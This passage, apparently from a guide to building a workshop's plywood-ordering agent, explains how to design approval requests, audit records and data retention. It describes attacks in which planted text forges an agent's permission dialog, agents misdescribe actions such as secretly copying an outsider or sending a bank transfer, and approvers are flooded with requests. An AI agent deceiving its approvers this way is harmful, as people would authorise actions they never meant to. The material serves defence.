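The workshop needs plywood even if no price falls to $50. When stock runs low, the code finds the lowest current price and proposes an order. Ten sheets at $60 would exceed the limit, so the owner has to approve the order.

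Many agents write their own approval requests, which gives an attacker a way to mislead the person approving them. The security company Checkmarx named this attack Lies-in-the-Loop. *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging* explains that text planted in material a programming agent reads can alter the agent's permission dialog. Harmless-looking padding can push a dangerous command out of view, and the attacker can also influence the summary shown with it. Checkmarx reported such problems in Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat in 2025. Anthropic considered them outside its threat model, and Microsoft said they didn't meet its definition of a vulnerability.

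The remedy is to have trusted code write the request from the order that it will actually submit. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, traces this principle to digital signatures and banking. The European Commission rules, for instance, require the payer to know the amount and the payee, and a change to either invalidates the payment's authentication code. The owner of the workshop would receive something like this:

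```text
ORDER      10 sheets of birch plywood, 18 mm
SUPPLIER   Northgate Timber (northgate.example)
TOTAL      $600.00, including delivery and tax
DELIVER TO The workshop
REASON     Stock is low. The total is over your $500 limit.
           [Refuse]   [Approve this order only]
```

The product and supplier names come from the owner's settings, because a supplier could put a misleading sentence in a product name. The approval covers only this order and expires if any part of the order changes.

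The request also leaves out any explanation by a model. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) used simulated approvers to test what happens when an agent lies about its action. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, but 3% when the approver saw a card written by trusted code. The card also had a box for the agent's explanation. When the approver believed whatever was in the box, attacks again succeeded 54% of the time, and removing the box cut this to 5%.

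Kodathala and colleagues also had 15 language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the card. In one attack, the agent secretly copied an outsider on an email, which all 15 models approved based on the description but refused based on the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text.

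*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to a browser. In one test, a button labelled "Save draft" sent a bank transfer. The card showed the real recipient and amount, and the browser checked both again as the request left. Across the models tested, attack success fell from 68–100% to zero. The approver was again simulated, so these studies show that the card contained the right information, but not that people would read it.

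In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), reviewers made fewer unsafe approvals and understood the action better when a screen organised the evidence around the action's consequences than when it showed the same evidence as a log. The sample was too small to be sure about the approval rates.

Orders are also easier to describe than most things agents do. Weng's prototype for programming agents flags any command it can't fully interpret, and it flagged 87% of 28,798 ordinary commands. People who see that many warnings will soon stop reading them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most of the surveyed products that ask for approval do so for single commands or calls. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a human approver, and attackers who flooded it with approval requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with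 limits on repeated requests. The workshop's code should therefore send no more than one approval request a day.

Payment products divide this work differently. In Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, the agent supplies the context that a person reads before approving a purchase, while payment controls can fix the amount, currency and merchant. The person should base the decision on any details the controls fix and treat the agent's context as unverified. AP2 does not allow a language model to run the screen where the user gives approval.

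### What to record

If an order goes wrong, the supplier's page may have changed by the time the owner looks at it. The harness therefore saves these records, each with the time:

| Record | What the owner can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Address requested and any redirects | Whether the agent reached the right endpoint |
| Exact response, with status, headers and body | What the supplier sent |
| Text passed to the reader, with the harness and model versions | Whether hidden text got past the filter |
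| Reader's answer and the result of each check | Which measure failed |
| Quote, approval request, order and supplier's reply | What the workshop agreed to buy |

The audit record needs to include both the response and the reader's text, because an investigator needs the response to check whether a sentence was visible on the page and the text to work out what the filter removed. The sample record from Irshad and colleagues includes the action, the warning signs and the user's decision, but not the page the agent had read. An investigator could see from it that the agent tried to make a transfer, but not what led it to try.

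These records help the owner but wouldn't prove much to a supplier, since the workshop could have edited them. Signed receipts, which AP2 provides for disputes, are better evidence of what each side accepted.

Saving three 100 KB pages and a 20 KB feed every five minutes takes about 92 MB a day, or 34 GB a year. Storing identical copies only once would save some space, though many pages include a code or timestamp that changes with every visit.

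Privacy is the larger concern. The saved responses can include reviewers' names, suppliers' internal notes and, on pages behind a login, the workshop's address and past orders. Anyone who broke into the archive would get all of this. The harness can reduce the risk by checking prices without logging in and by removing passwords, cookies and payment details before it saves anything. The archive should be encrypted, and the agent should have no access to it.

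The workshop might keep complete responses for 30 days, and those that led to an order until the period for returns and payment disputes has ended. After that, it could keep only the prices, times and hashes. A hash can confirm that someone else's copy of a page is genuine, but it can't recover a deleted page, so an attack discovered after two months might be impossible to reconstruct. Anyone who uses an AI agent to investigate an old response should give it no credentials or tools that can change anything, because the saved page still contains whatever instructions misled the first agent.
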